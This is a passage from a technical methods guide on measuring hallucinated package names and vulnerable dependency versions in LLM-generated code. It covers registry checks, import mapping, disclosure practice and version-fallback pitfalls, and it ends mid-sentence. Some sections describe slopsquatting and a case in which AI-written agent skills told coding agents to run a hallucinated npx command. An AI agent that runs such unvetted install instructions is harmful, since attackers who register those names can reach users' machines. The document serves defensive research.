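PyPI treats several spellings as one name. Under the rule in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Names and normalization*, a tool converts the name to lower case and replaces every run of hyphens, underscores and full stops with a single hyphen. `Friendly-Bard`, `friendly_bard` and `friendly.bard` all become `friendly-bard`. In Python this takes one line:

```
re.sub(r"[-_.]+", "-", name).lower()
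```

The pipeline should apply the rule to manifest lines, registry data and advisories. Otherwise it will count PyYAML and pyyaml as two packages, and a lookup under one spelling may miss records filed under the other.

The pipeline should keep the original spelling of each import name until it has mapped the name to a package. Python imports are case-sensitive, and `import PIL` loads the image library Pillow. A pipeline that normalizes the name first will search for a package called `pil`. PyPI has a long-dormant package with that name, so the pipeline will check the wrong package without raising an error.

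The Python rule doesn't carry over to npm, where a hyphen and an underscore make different names. Applying it there would merge unrelated packages.

### Names that need no package

The extractor has already removed standard-library modules and the answer's own files from the imports, but it should not do the same for install commands. Pip makes no exception for standard-library names, so `pip install asyncio` downloads whatever PyPI hosts under that name, and the check should include that package.

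Matching also depends on the assumed Python version. The distutils module was in the standard library through Python 3.11, but programs that import it in 3.12 or later need setuptools. A list that combines the standard-library modules of several Python versions treats distutils as built in, which avoids wrongly flagging it as hallucinated but misses the dependency on setuptools.

Local modules that the extractor fails to filter out rarely show up as errors, because many short words are registered package names. Churilov reports about 857,000 registered names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a script that searched a month of coding-agent transcripts for install commands and picked up "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences. All three were registered packages. Such mistakes add harmless-looking packages to the denominator, which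 lowers the vulnerability rate per package.

### Mapping imports to packages

The remaining imports need a table. These examples show the main difficulties:

| Import | Package | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| `yaml` | pyyaml | different name |
| `sklearn` | scikit-learn | different name |
| `PIL` | pillow | a long-dormant package, pil, also exists |
| `cv2` | opencv-python or a variant | several packages provide it |
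| `google.protobuf` | protobuf | many packages share "google" |
| `azure.mgmt.search` | azure-mgmt-search | many packages share "azure" |
| `_pytest` | pytest | one package provides several modules |

A common choice for matching import names to packages is the table in pipreqs, a tool that writes a requirements.txt from a project's imports. Churilov used this table, which he says covers about 1,157 common import names. He fixed the file at one commit, which is good practice because any edit to the table can change the results. He still counts rarer mismatches between import and package names as hallucinations, mostly among names that few models produce.

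A small table can cover most cases, but it leaves gaps. Raj and Sahu wrote one with 24 entries, and in 300 prompts it resolved 29 names using only four of them. They list a module that comes with setuptools as absent from PyPI, so at least one of the names they counted as invented probably came from correct code.

If the table has no entry, the pipeline can try the import name as the package name. This guess is usually right, but the pipeline should record it as a guess because a common word may match an unrelated package.

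Several packages can provide the same import. OpenCV's developers publish a standard package, a "headless" one for servers without a display, and versions with extra modules, all of which provide `cv2`. The search library faiss comes as faiss-cpu or faiss-gpu. Advisories are listed by package name, so the choice of package can change the result of the check.

The best evidence of which package a name refers to is an install command or manifest line in the same answer. Without one, the pipeline needs a default fixed in advance, such as the most downloaded package. Repeating the advisory lookup with the other candidate packages shows whether the default affects the vulnerability rate.

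**Several packages under one prefix.** A namespace package lets separate projects put modules under a shared name, such as `azure` or `google`. The table should therefore contain full paths, and the pipeline should use the longest entry that matches the start of the import. For `google.cloud.storage.client`, it should choose an entry for `google.cloud.storage` over one for `google.cloud`. For imports like `from google.cloud import storage`, the pipeline should first join the two parts into `google.cloud.storage`.

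The whole matching step looks like this:

```
function match(declaration, answer):
    if declaration is an import:
        if it is standard library or defined in answer:
            return nothing
        options = longest table entry matching the import path
        if options is empty:
            package = import name            # label as a guess
        else if answer installs one of options:
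            package = that one
        else:
            package = default among options
    else:
        package = name as written            # no mapping

    return normalize(package)                # PyPI rule only
```

The `else` branch leaves install targets unmapped because pip fetches exactly the package named. For example, `pip install cv2` does not install opencv-python, even though `import cv2` requires it.

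### Import names in package metadata

Until recently, Python packages had no current standard field for recording the modules they provide. Cannon (2025) proposed two such fields in *PEP 794*. Import-Name lists modules that only the project provides, and Import-Namespace lists prefixes that the project shares with others. For azure-mgmt-search, Import-Name would contain `azure.mgmt.search`, and Import-Namespace would contain `azure` and `azure.mgmt`. For pytest, Import-Name would contain `_pytest`, `py` and `pytest`.

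The Python community accepted *PEP 794* on 5 September 2025, and its fields are part of version 2.5 in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications*. An empty Import-Name field means that the project has nothing to import. If the field is missing, the import name is unknown, though a tool that needs one may assume it is the project name with underscores in place of hyphens. In the discussion that led to the approval of *PEP 794*, a participant noted that this rule wrongly gives `flufl_enum` for the project flufl.enum.

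Adoption is at an early stage. *Mark various accepted PEPs as Final* (ZeroIntensity, 2026) proposed moving PEP 794 to "Final", but ZeroIntensity reverted that change after a reviewer objected that tools had not rolled out support. PEP 794 stayed at "Accepted" when the Python team merged the remaining changes on 15 June 2026. The build tool Hatchling has since added support for metadata 2.5 in version 1.32.0 (Hatch, *Announcement*), and Hatch also made 2.5 the default metadata version. Releases built with older tools will still lack the fields, so a pipeline can't yet use them in place of its table.

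The fields also pose a security risk, because anyone can publish a package whose metadata lists `PIL`. Cannon advises tools to treat the entries as potentially inaccurate. A tool can use them to confirm that a well-known package provides a module, but if it searches all of PyPI for packages that list the module and takes the first result, it could select an attacker's package.

For a few hundred unmatched imports, the pipeline can inspect the files of likely packages. A wheel, Python's ready-to-install package format, is a zip archive, so the pipeline can read its list of files by downloading only part of it.

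### When no package matches

A 404 response from a registry means that it has no public entry under that name at that moment. There are several possible reasons, and only one of them is that the model invented a package. The pipeline should test for the others first, in this order:

| Label | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction noise | A path, alias, placeholder or fragment | Remove it and fix the extractor |
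| Invalid name | The registry's naming rules forbid it | Count separately |
| Import name of a real package | It occurs only in imports, and an existing package provides it | Use that package |
| Private or scoped name | It belongs to a private source, a framework or an owned npm scope | Count separately, with the reason |
| Removed package | Registry history or an older name list contains it | Count separately |
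| Security placeholder | The registry replaced a malicious package with an empty one | Count separately |
| Hallucinated package | All checks find nothing, or the package is newer than the output | Count as hallucinated |
| Unknown | Checks fail, disagree or leave the date unclear | Report as a range |

The procedure should cover security placeholders because the registry returns a normal response for them instead of a 404, so a pipeline that only tests for existence would accept them as ordinary packages.

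A valid PyPI name contains only ASCII letters, digits, full stops, underscores and hyphens, and begins and ends with a letter or digit. npm's rules for new packages forbid spaces and line breaks, among other things. Nobody can register an invalid name, so estimates of slopsquatting risk should exclude such names. But an install command with an invalid name still fails, and a study of how often generated code installs correctly should count that failure.

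The third row applies only to names that never appear as install targets, a rule Churilov follows. `import cv2` is correct code, but if the model also writes `pip install cv2`, the user will request a package called cv2 from PyPI, so the name has to stay in the check.

Only the owner of an npm scope such as @babel can publish packages under it. A scoped name that is missing from the registry may be a private package, a module that a framework supplies under a special name, or a name the model made up. Churilov reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made up `@opentelemetry/auto`, which is not among the 170 packages in the @opentelemetry scope. This mistake breaks the code, but an outside attacker cannot register the name.

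The setting helps tell these cases apart. A model that answers public programming questions has no access to a company's private packages, so an unknown scoped name is probably invented. An agent working in a company's repository may well use private packages. Of the 34 package names that Schipper's agents tried to install in August 2026, the only one missing from the public registries was his own unpublished package.

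Framework modules are harder to match to packages. `@ember/service` is a valid import in the web framework Ember, which supplies it through its main package, ember-source, but the registry has no package called `@ember/service`. Churilov counts four @ember names as hallucinations because his exception for import names uses pipreqs, which covers only Python. These four account for 148 of the 209 mentions of npm names that all five of his models invented. He says that models also use this naming convention in install commands, where it would be an error, but he doesn't say how many of the 148 mentions were in install commands. A JavaScript study needs its own table of framework modules to avoid counting valid imports as hallucinations.

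**Removed packages.** The npm registry keeps some history for packages that their owners have unpublished, but PyPI returns the same 404 for a deleted project as for one that never existed. An old list of PyPI names can help tell them apart, because a name on the list that now returns a 404 was once a package.

### Churilov's checks against the live registries

Version 4 of Churilov's study, from November 2026, has the most careful published procedure. Earlier versions compared names with fixed lists from 2025, so any package published between the list's date and the model's output would look invented.

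In the new version, he checked 2,464 distinct names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry. For PyPI, he used the JSON API and the Simple API, the index that installers read. For npm, he used the registry's own record and deps.dev, a separate package database. He classified a package as existing if the response code was 200, absent if it was 404, and unknown if he got any other result, such as a timeout.

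He ran the checks twice, on 7 and 8 November, with at least 12 hours between rounds. A name counted as absent only if both methods returned a 404 in both rounds. If the methods disagreed, he classed it as unknown. The checks took 14,821 requests, at no more than one per second to each server, and he logged every response with its time, status code and a hash of its contents. He got no server errors and hit no rate limits, so the second round was mostly a precaution.

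The models had generated their answers in April, more than six months earlier, so Churilov also recorded when each package was created. For npm, the registry gives the date. For PyPI, he took the earliest file upload that was still visible, which may be too late if the owner has deleted older files. He then applied three rules:

- If the package existed before the model generated the name, the name was not a hallucination.
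- If the package appeared afterwards, the name was a hallucination that somebody later registered.
- If the order was unclear, the name was unknown.

These rules also affect the vulnerability figures. If a model invents a name in April and somebody registers it in July, a pipeline that only tests for existence in November will treat it as a real package, probably find no advisories, and count it as safe. Churilov found 25 such names.

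The procedure could still miss some names. His candidates were the names that the older lists lacked, so the new checks could only remove names from the total. A package that was on those lists but disappeared before April would apparently never have become a candidate. A new study can avoid this by checking every extracted name on the day of generation and saving the responses. It could repeat the check later to find new registrations.

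Churilov wrote his plan before the first live check and logged 20 decisions and changes made after the plan. Thirteen of these, including the rule for import names, came before the check. He kept the log in a local repository, so his word is the only evidence for the dates.

### What the corrections changed

The corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The table shows how many mentions Churilov removed for each reason.

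| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated mentions before | 1,394 | 1,866 | 1,974 | 1,531 | 1,190 |
| Import names of real packages | −189 | −202 | −207 | −164 | −144 |
| Package already existed | −51 | −63 | −77 | −63 | −45 |
| Invalid names | −44 | −169 | −49 | −36 | −7 |
| Unknown | −11 | −23 | −14 | −15 | −12 |
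| Spelling variants and other | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Hallucinated mentions after | 1,098 | 1,407 | 1,625 | 1,251 | 982 |
| Rate before, % of mentions | 4.62 | 5.41 | 5.80 | 5.89 | 6.10 |
| Rate after, % of mentions | 3.63 | 4.09 | 4.77 | 4.80 | 5.02 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate fell by 0.99 percentage points. About 0.63 points of that drop came from 189 mentions in which the model had written a correct import name but the checker had looked for a package with the wrong name. Packages newer than the old list account for another 0.17 points. Counting all 11 unknown mentions as hallucinations would raise the rate only from 3.63% to about 3.67%.

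Across the five models, import names account for 906 of the 1,592 removed mentions, or 57%, but only 54 distinct names. Because so few names caused more than half of the error, there is good reason to check the most frequent unmatched names by hand before publishing a rate.

The corrections also narrowed the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.79 to about 0.46 points, and nearly all of the change came from Sonnet's 169 invalid names. Counting those names as hallucinations would make the gap much larger. Neither way of counting is wrong, but they measure different kinds of failure.

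Churilov found that the stored data listed 139 names as invented by all five models, not the reported 127. He removed 35 of them, which left 104. Of the 35, 26 came only from correct import statements. This set is particularly prone to such errors because a correct import is the kind of name that five models will agree on.

### How the rates compare with 2024

The main earlier measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov reports that invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package references for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. They collected 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model. *PackMonitor* cites an overall rate of 19.7%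 from the same study.

These figures are out of date. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's 2026 study, had a hallucination rate of 4.80%, close to those of the commercial models. Spracklen and colleagues found more hallucinations in JavaScript than in Python, but in the 2026 study every model hallucinated more in Python (4.38% to 5.95% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.67% to 2.93%).

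Churilov concludes that the 2026 models match the best commercial models of 2024. That may be slightly generous, because he compares his corrected rates with 2024 rates that had not been checked the same way. Before correction, his rates ranged from 4.62% to 6.10%, which spans the 2024 commercial average. The evidence for a large improvement among open-weight models is stronger, though it comes from a single model.

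Rates also depend on the tasks. Churilov reused the 2024 prompts and found that invented names made up 4.79% and 5.44% of mentions in the two sets written by a language model, against 2.28% and 3.10% in the two sets from Stack Overflow. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) collected 1,734 Python snippets from six models for *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. After they accounted for import names, the rate was close to zero on ordinary tasks from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They checked only imports, and benchmark tasks probably stick to well-known libraries, so the result doesn't contradict Churilov's. But it suggests that an average over mixed prompts is a poor guide to the rate in routine work.

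### Existing packages that the model did not mean

A name that exists in the registry may lead to the wrong package. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files in Python needs tabula-py, but Schipper checked PyPI on 2 September 2026 and found that `pip install tabula` gets an unrelated text-table formatter last released in November 2012. The name haystack belongs to a tool that searches a process's memory for C data structures, not to the AI framework haystack-ai. The package called faiss had a single release, from 2019.

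Researchers disagree about whether suspicious packages that exist on PyPI count as hallucinations. Raj and Sahu count them, using a detector that first checks whether PyPI has the name, then uses a classifier to flag packages with suspicious metadata. Of 823 package verdicts, 179 (21.7%) were "hallucinated", which included 89 names missing from PyPI and 90 existing packages. Churilov's rule would clear any package that existed before the model named it. Counting only the missing names would roughly halve the rate, to 10.8%.

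There is a good argument for the broader definition, because a user who installs tabula will not get the PDF tool, and an invented name that an attacker has already registered will pass any test for existence. But Raj and Sahu combine imports with install commands, so their figure can include correct imports. Six of the flagged names (pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage) account for 54 of the 90 flags, and each matches the correct import name of a well-known package, apart from the capital letters in PIL. For example, `import tabula` is the right way to load tabula-py. Raj and Sahu's table of import names could not correct this, because the detector uses it only after a 404.

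They chose that order for security. If the table came first, an attacker could register a package called cv2, and the detector would accept the name because it maps to opencv-python. This precaution is sensible for a tool that decides whether to run `pip install cv2`, but in a measurement of what models write, it counts correct imports as errors. Their published counts don't show how many of the 54 were imports. If all of them were, the rate would fall from 21.7% to 15.2%.

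The classifier is also weak evidence that a package is bad. Two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, supply 82% of its signal. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that PyPI's public data shows almost no maintainer counts, and that they did not inspect every flagged package. Some flagged packages may be small but legitimate projects.

Hillah and colleagues handle the uncertainty better by giving each flag a probability. On 100 prompts about obscure or invented libraries, they flagged two real PyPI packages in ten snippets because the packages were new and listed no author. They put the probability of a problem at about 0.30 and stressed that both packages may be legitimate, so such a flag justifies only a closer look.

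A vulnerability study can label such packages "wrong but existing" and exclude them from the hallucination rate. The label should require an install command or manifest line, plus evidence that the code needs another package. For example, `pip install tabula` with a call to tabula-py's `read_pdf` function qualifies, but `import tabula` alone doesn't. The advisory lookup should still use tabula, because the user would install that package. Abandoned packages with few users rarely have advisories, so the lookup will probably find none even though the program doesn't work.

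### Registered names and malware

Hillah and colleagues credit Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term slopsquatting in April 2025. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, and registration is free. A name that several models invent is more useful to an attacker because one package can reach users of all those models.

Only 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 names that Churilov classed as hallucinated had been registered within about six months. He can't say how many of these packages were attacks, because he looked only at the metadata of most of them, and researchers and defenders also reserve names. One package carried malware, which npm later removed. Another was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation.

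Models also suggest names under which registries once hosted malware. Churilov found at least 23: 13 npm names that were already security placeholders when the models produced them, and ten PyPI names with records of malicious packages from before 2026. His headline rate excludes them because the npm placeholders already existed and the removed PyPI packages have no creation date. A pipeline should report such names separately and check them against malicious-package records, which a search for ordinary vulnerabilities may not include.

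An invented name can also spread without a model inventing it again. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the name react-codeshift to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written "skills" (instruction files for coding agents) to a public repository. Two of them told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately. The name seems to combine two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By the time Eriksen registered the name as a harmless placeholder on 14 January 2026, the instruction had reached 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies.

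Eriksen then watched the downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which he attributes to registry mirrors and security scanners, and then one to four a day. Downloads of other unused names he had registered dropped to zero after the first day, so he concludes that agents were following the instructions. That is likely, although download counts don't identify who is downloading. No attack took place.

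The react-codeshift case shows that a pipeline's extractor should treat `npx`, `bunx`, `pnpm dlx` and `yarn dlx` as install commands. The pipeline also needs each package's creation date, because react-codeshift exists today but did not exist when a model wrote the name in October 2025.

### Publishing the results without the names

Researchers should not publish invented names that anyone can still register. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent his list of names that all five models had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. The next day he accidentally committed the list to his public repository. He noticed in July, but it remained in the repository's history until November, and someone else's copy is still online.

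He used the accident to test whether publication leads to registrations. The main comparison matched published names with similar unpublished ones that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points.

This is weak reassurance because, by Churilov's own calculation, the study could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if it reached about 10.5%. The list also drew little attention (the archived copy had 20 recorded downloads), so a widely read article that printed the same names might have a different effect. Of the 13 names he printed in the paper itself, one was registered, which is too few to show anything.

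Researchers can publish the number of names in each category, the rates, the code and the rules. They can share the full list of names privately with the registries and with other researchers who need it to check the work. Hashing the names gives little protection, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Published examples can use a placeholder or a name from an npm scope that already has an owner, as Churilov's examples now do.

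Registry staff can also identify which names an outsider could register. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its list of prohibited names and its normalization rules left 41 of the disclosed Python names open to registration. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open. These reviews covered the earlier, uncorrected list, so they don't give a current total, but they show that a count of hallucinated names overstates the number an attacker could use.

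## Choosing a version when the model gives none, a range or one that does not exist

The flask, pyyaml and OpenCV lines in the constructed web-service answer still need versions before the pipeline can look them up. The researcher has to decide what to check for each, and in some studies this decision accounts for more of the findings than the model does.

The pipeline should search the rest of the model's answer for a version before assigning one itself. If a program imports from the same package on three lines and the model put a version comment on only one, that version should apply to all three.

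### When there is no version

There are four common policies, and each answers a different question.

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Leave the package unscored | How often does the model itself write a vulnerable version? |
| Newest release on the day of generation | What would a user get by installing at once? |
| Newest release on the snapshot date | What would a user get by installing at the time of the study? |
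| Infer a version from the API calls | Which releases would the code work with? |

Leaving packages unscored keeps the researcher's choices out of the result, but it can leave very few packages to score. GPT-5.4 wrote a version for only about 176 of its 2,728 library uses under PinTrace's manifest prompt. Those 176 may also be unusual, since a model probably writes versions most often for packages that were pinned in its training data. A rate calculated this way should always appear beside the share of packages that had a version.

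Using the newest release imitates pip. The newest release as of the day of generation better reflects what a user received, but models sampled in different weeks may then get different versions of the same package. A single snapshot date gives every model the same fallback version of each package, so the remaining differences between models come from which packages they chose and how often they specified versions.

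Suppose the model gave the constructed answer on 1 September 2025 and the snapshot date is 1 March 2026. On the first date, the newest version of flask was 3.1.2, released on 19 August 2025. By the second, it was 3.1.3, released in February 2026 to fix a security flaw that can lead a caching server to store pages meant for one logged-in user. GitHub published the advisory on 19 February 2026, according to GCVE's *GHSA-68RP-WP8R-4726* (2026), and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2151* (2026) lists versions 3.1.2 and below as vulnerable.

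| Release checked | Advisories up to 1 September 2025 | Advisories up to 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| flask 3.1.2 | No match | One match |
| flask 3.1.3 | Not yet released | No match |

A user who ran pip on either day got a version with no known vulnerability. The only match comes from checking the older release against the newer advisories, which is the situation of someone who installed flask in September and never updated it. That situation is reasonable to study, but most readers will not expect a figure about models that gave no version to measure it. The safest default is to use releases and advisories from the same day. Matches will then be rare, and most will be for packages whose maintainers have not fixed a known flaw.

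A more ambitious option is to infer the version from the code. For example, Flask 2.3 removed the function `before_first_request`, so a program that uses it needs version 2.2.5 or earlier. Most programs give no such clue. The constructed answer probably uses only functions that Flask has had for many years, so many releases would fit and the pipeline would still have to pick one.

The inference is also error-prone. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's code with ty, a type checker that compares the code's calls with the functions in the installed packages. It marked 22.65% of the tasks in their BigCodeBench subset as incompatible, a figure that includes failed installs, but more than a third of those tasks passed their tests when run. A type checker is better used for checking whether the code would run with the fallback version than for choosing the version.

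The newest release that an installer will choose depends on the user's Python version, because installers skip releases that don't support it. In an example from Astral's *Resolution*, the documentation for the installer uv, the newest usable numpy is 1.24.4 on Python 3.8, 2.0.2 on Python 3.9 and 2.2.0 on Python 3.10 or later. The constructed answer's Dockerfile specifies Python 3.9, and Django 6.0 requires 3.12, so an unpinned Django line in that answer would install a 4.2 release.

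In PinTrace, Wang and colleagues assigned the newest release to every package without a version, then repeated their compatibility tests on older versions of Python. For GPT-5.4's manifest answers, the share of tasks that passed the static check fell from 91.64% on Python 3.12 to 2.95% on Python 3.8. They treat this drop as a risk of leaving versions out. But pip on Python 3.8 would have looked for older releases, so much of the drop probably comes from assigning an exact version where the model gave none.

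### When there is a range

The line `pyyaml>=5.1` allowed twelve final releases on the snapshot date, from 5.1 (13 March 2019) to 6.0.3 (25 September 2025). Three vulnerabilities in how PyYAML loads untrusted files affect the early releases. CVE-2019-20477 covers 5.1 to 5.1.2, CVE-2020-1747 covers releases before 5.3.1, and CVE-2020-14343 covers releases before 5.4, which came out in January 2021.

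| Rule | What the pipeline checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest allowed version | 6.0.3 | No match |
| Oldest allowed version | 5.1 | Three CVEs |
| Share of allowed versions | All twelve | Six vulnerable, or 50% |

A new user would normally get the newest allowed version, so it should be the main result. The oldest is the worst case that the line permits. It could matter to someone who already has pyyaml 5.1 installed, because pip would leave that copy in place. To find the oldest versions, a pipeline can use uv's `--resolution lowest-direct` option, which selects the lowest compatible version of each direct dependency and the newest of everything else.

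The share of allowed versions that are vulnerable measures how well the line keeps vulnerable releases out, not how likely a user is to get one. Half of the pyyaml releases are vulnerable, but hardly anyone who installs from this line today will get one of them. The share also depends on how often the maintainers publish. A project that issued ten releases while a flaw was present would score worse than one that issued two over the same period.

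Ranges with an upper limit need more attention. `pyyaml>=5.1,<5.4` looks almost the same as the original line, but every version it allows is vulnerable, including the newest, 5.3.1. The pipeline should therefore also store whether any version in each range is vulnerable and whether all of them are. If all of them are, a fresh install will be vulnerable until somebody edits the line.

PinTrace's manifest prompt allowed version ranges, but the published method includes a rule only for missing versions. A reader therefore can't tell which release the researchers checked for a line such as `>=5.1`. Any new study should state which release it checks when the model gives a range.

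### Resolving as of a past date

All three main installers can ignore releases that are newer than a given date, but they treat the boundary differently.

In uv, the option is `--exclude-newer`. It compares the date with the upload time of each file, not the release date of the version, which matters when maintainers add files to an old release. Pip added its own option, `--uploaded-prior-to`, in version 26.0 in January 2026. ichard26 (2026), in *What's new in pip 26.0*, warns that the two options treat a bare date differently: given 2025-01-01, pip stops at the start of that day, while uv includes the whole day. Both interpret a bare date in the computer's local time zone, so the pipeline should give a full timestamp in UTC.

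For JavaScript, npm's *Config* describes `--before`, which limits npm to versions available on or before a given date. An npm package usually has a `latest` tag that points to the version npm installs by default. If that version was published after the date, npm uses the most recent remaining version with a lower version number.

These commands find versions for the packages in a manifest as of 1 September 2025:

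```
uv pip compile requirements.txt --no-deps \
    --python-version 3.9 --python-platform linux \
    --exclude-newer 2025-09-01T00:00:00Z

pip install -r requirements.txt --no-deps \
    --dry-run --ignore-installed --report result.json \
    --uploaded-prior-to 2025-09-01T00:00:00Z

npm install --package-lock-only --ignore-scripts \
    --before=2025-09-01T00:00:00Z
```

The `--no-deps` option limits the two Python commands to the packages that the model named. The npm command also records transitive dependencies in the lockfile. One bad line can make the whole command fail, as the OpenCV line in the constructed answer would, so it is better to submit each package separately at this stage. The next stage covers conflicts between pins.

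The commands should run in an empty directory and a fresh environment. Astral explains that uv prefers versions it finds in an existing output file or installation, so one answer's versions could carry over into the next. Settings on the researcher's machine can also interfere. In npm, the `min-release-age-exclude` list exempts packages from `--before` as well as from the minimum release age.

Private registries and mirrors may not supply upload times. If a file has no upload time, uv treats it as unavailable, while pip stops with an error, according to pip's *User Guide*. The error is more useful in a study, because uv could choose an older version with a known upload time without warning. AWS's *Package version age gating* recommends treating the age of a release without an upload time as unverifiable.

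These options hide the newer files in today's registry but don't restore its past state. If an owner has deleted a release since September, the installer can't choose it, although a user in September would have got it. This is another reason to save registry responses on the day of generation.

In a large study, the pipeline can fetch each package's release list once and choose the version itself, without running an installer for every answer. deps.dev gives each version's publication time, where the registry reports one, and marks the default version, the one an installer picks when the user gives none. That mark shows the current default, so for a past date the pipeline has to work out the default from the publication times.

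### Yanked releases and pre-releases

A package owner can yank a release from PyPI, which leaves the files in place but marks the release as one installers should avoid. Pip and uv skip yanked releases when they choose a version, but still install one if the user pins it exactly. The pipeline should likewise exclude yanked releases when it chooses a fallback or resolves a range, but keep and label a yanked release that the model pinned.

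Wang and colleagues instead counted yanked versions as invalid, which can remove vulnerable versions from the results. For example, the maintainers of requests yanked 2.32.0 because of problems with a security fix, but `pip install requests==2.32.0` still installs it, with a warning. That version has a known vulnerability that was fixed in 2.32.4.

Pre-releases are test versions that maintainers publish before a final release. By default, pip ignores them unless the specifier names one or no stable version satisfies the specifier, and uv's default is similar. A pipeline that takes the highest version number could assign a beta that pip would not install.

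Following the installer's defaults usually gives the version a user would get. For stricter control, pip 26.0 added `--only-final` to exclude pre-releases and `--all-releases` to allow them. A check should also record the installer's version, because the way it handles pre-releases changes. In January 2026, only pre-releases matched the line `sqlalchemy>=2,!=2.0.*`. Pip 26.0 fixed a long-standing bug that could wrongly exclude them, and it now resolves the line to 2.1.0b1.

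### How a fallback can create the finding

PinTrace's manifest results include many vulnerable versions that the models did not write. Wang and colleagues counted 427 vulnerable versions for GPT-5.4, but the model had written only about 176 versions in total. Even if all of those were vulnerable, at least 251 of the 427 must be newest releases that the fallback rule assigned. The same subtraction gives a minimum for three other models.

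| Model | Versions written (approx.) | Vulnerable versions counted | Minimum from fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 176 | 427 | 251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 228 | 495 | 267 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 224 | 350 | 126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 462 | 536 | 74 |

The other six models wrote more versions than the study counted as vulnerable, so the subtraction gives no minimum for them. For the models that do have a minimum, the true number is probably well above it. Under the comment prompt, where GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all the versions itself, 40.51% were vulnerable. If the same share of its 176 manifest versions was vulnerable, GPT-5.4 wrote about 71 of the 427 vulnerable versions, and the other 356 or so came from the fallback.

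The count by task supports the same conclusion. The study classed 281 of GPT-5.4's 1,000 manifest answers as exposed to a vulnerability. At most 176 of them can contain a version the model wrote, so at least 105 were classed as exposed only because of the fallback.

One reason the newest releases had so many known vulnerabilities is that some packages have no clean release. Wang and colleagues found none for 8.67% of the libraries in their dataset. The most frequent vulnerable pair in the study, django 6.0.1, suggests another cause. It appears 400 times across all ten models under the comment prompt, about 6% of the 6,378 vulnerable assignments the researchers analysed.

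Most of the models could not have learned this version in training. Django 6.0 came out on 3 December 2025 and 6.0.1 in January 2026. Nine of the ten models have training cutoffs in August 2025 or earlier. Llama 4 Scout and the two Qwen3 models were public by July 2025.

The study checked whether models had guessed version numbers from after their cutoffs. The most widespread was numpy 2.2.5, which six models wrote, while GPT-5.4 wrote none. If all ten models had written `django==6.0.1`, it would have been more widespread than numpy 2.2.5, and GPT-5.4's count would not be zero. So nearly all of the 400 must be fallback versions.

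Wang and colleagues seem to have found vulnerabilities in Django 6.0.1 because their registry data were older than their advisories. Version 6.0.1 was the newest release only until 3 February 2026, when version 6.0.2 fixed six security issues, three of them of high severity, according to Django (2026). The advisories must date from 19 February or later, because they include the flask flaw that GitHub published that day. The study dates both sets of data to February 2026, but they appear to be at least 16 days apart. If the registry data had been from the same day as the advisories, the fallback would have been a later Django release without those six issues.

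**Flask 3.1.2** is a slightly weaker case. It appears for at least nine of the ten models and came out on 19 August 2025, after eight of the cutoffs. GPT-5.4's cutoff is in the same month and Qwen3.5-397B's is in January 2026, so the version might have been in their training data. The others could only have guessed it, and the numpy result again suggests that they didn't. The advisory came out after every cutoff, so the vulnerability could not have been in any model's training data. The flaw is fairly minor, rated Medium in one OSV record and Low, under a newer CVSS version, in OSV's *CVE-2026-27205* (2026).

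Wang and colleagues interpret these results differently. They cite django 6.0.1, requests 2.31.0 and flask 3.1.2 as evidence that the models share a bias because they trained on similar data. They argue that a version that has been public for years appears in more documentation and dependency files, so models output it more often, and that it has also had more time to accumulate known vulnerabilities.

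That is a good explanation for requests 2.31.0, which dates from May 2023 and makes up 75% of the versions the models wrote for requests. It also fits the age of the written versions, whose median release date is 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. It doesn't fit django 6.0.1, which was a few weeks old. All ten models have that Django version because the same rule supplied the missing version for all of them.

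In its advice to developers, the paper states that "unspecified dependencies cannot carry known CVEs", but its fallback rule assigns CVEs to those dependencies.

The gap between snapshots may also affect the finding that 95.11% of the vulnerable pairs had no CVE-free release in the same major series. Flask 3.1.3 fixed the February flaw within the 3.x series. Every 3.x version would look vulnerable in registry data from before that release, so a developer would seem to need a major upgrade when a small one was enough.

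### When the version does not exist

Under the comment prompt, 2,998 of 26,691 library uses (11.23%) had a version that the researchers could not match to a PyPI release. In 2,757 cases the package existed but the version did not. In the other 241 the researchers counted the package name as wrong, but some of these are matching errors, such as `scikit_learn`, which PyPI's naming rules treat as scikit-learn.

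The denominator of 26,691 includes library uses for which the model wrote no version. These received a fallback version, which exists by definition, so including them lowers the error rate. The models wrote only about 20,000 versions, and 2,757 of those, nearly 14%, do not exist. Qwen3-30B has the highest rate of invalid versions as a share of the versions it wrote, 20.61%. Its rate as a share of all library uses is the lowest, 7.32%, mainly because it wrote so few versions.

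MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each produced the constructed answer's `opencv-python==4.8.0` 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B did so 14 times. An exact match fails without the fourth number, but other operators would work with the same digits:

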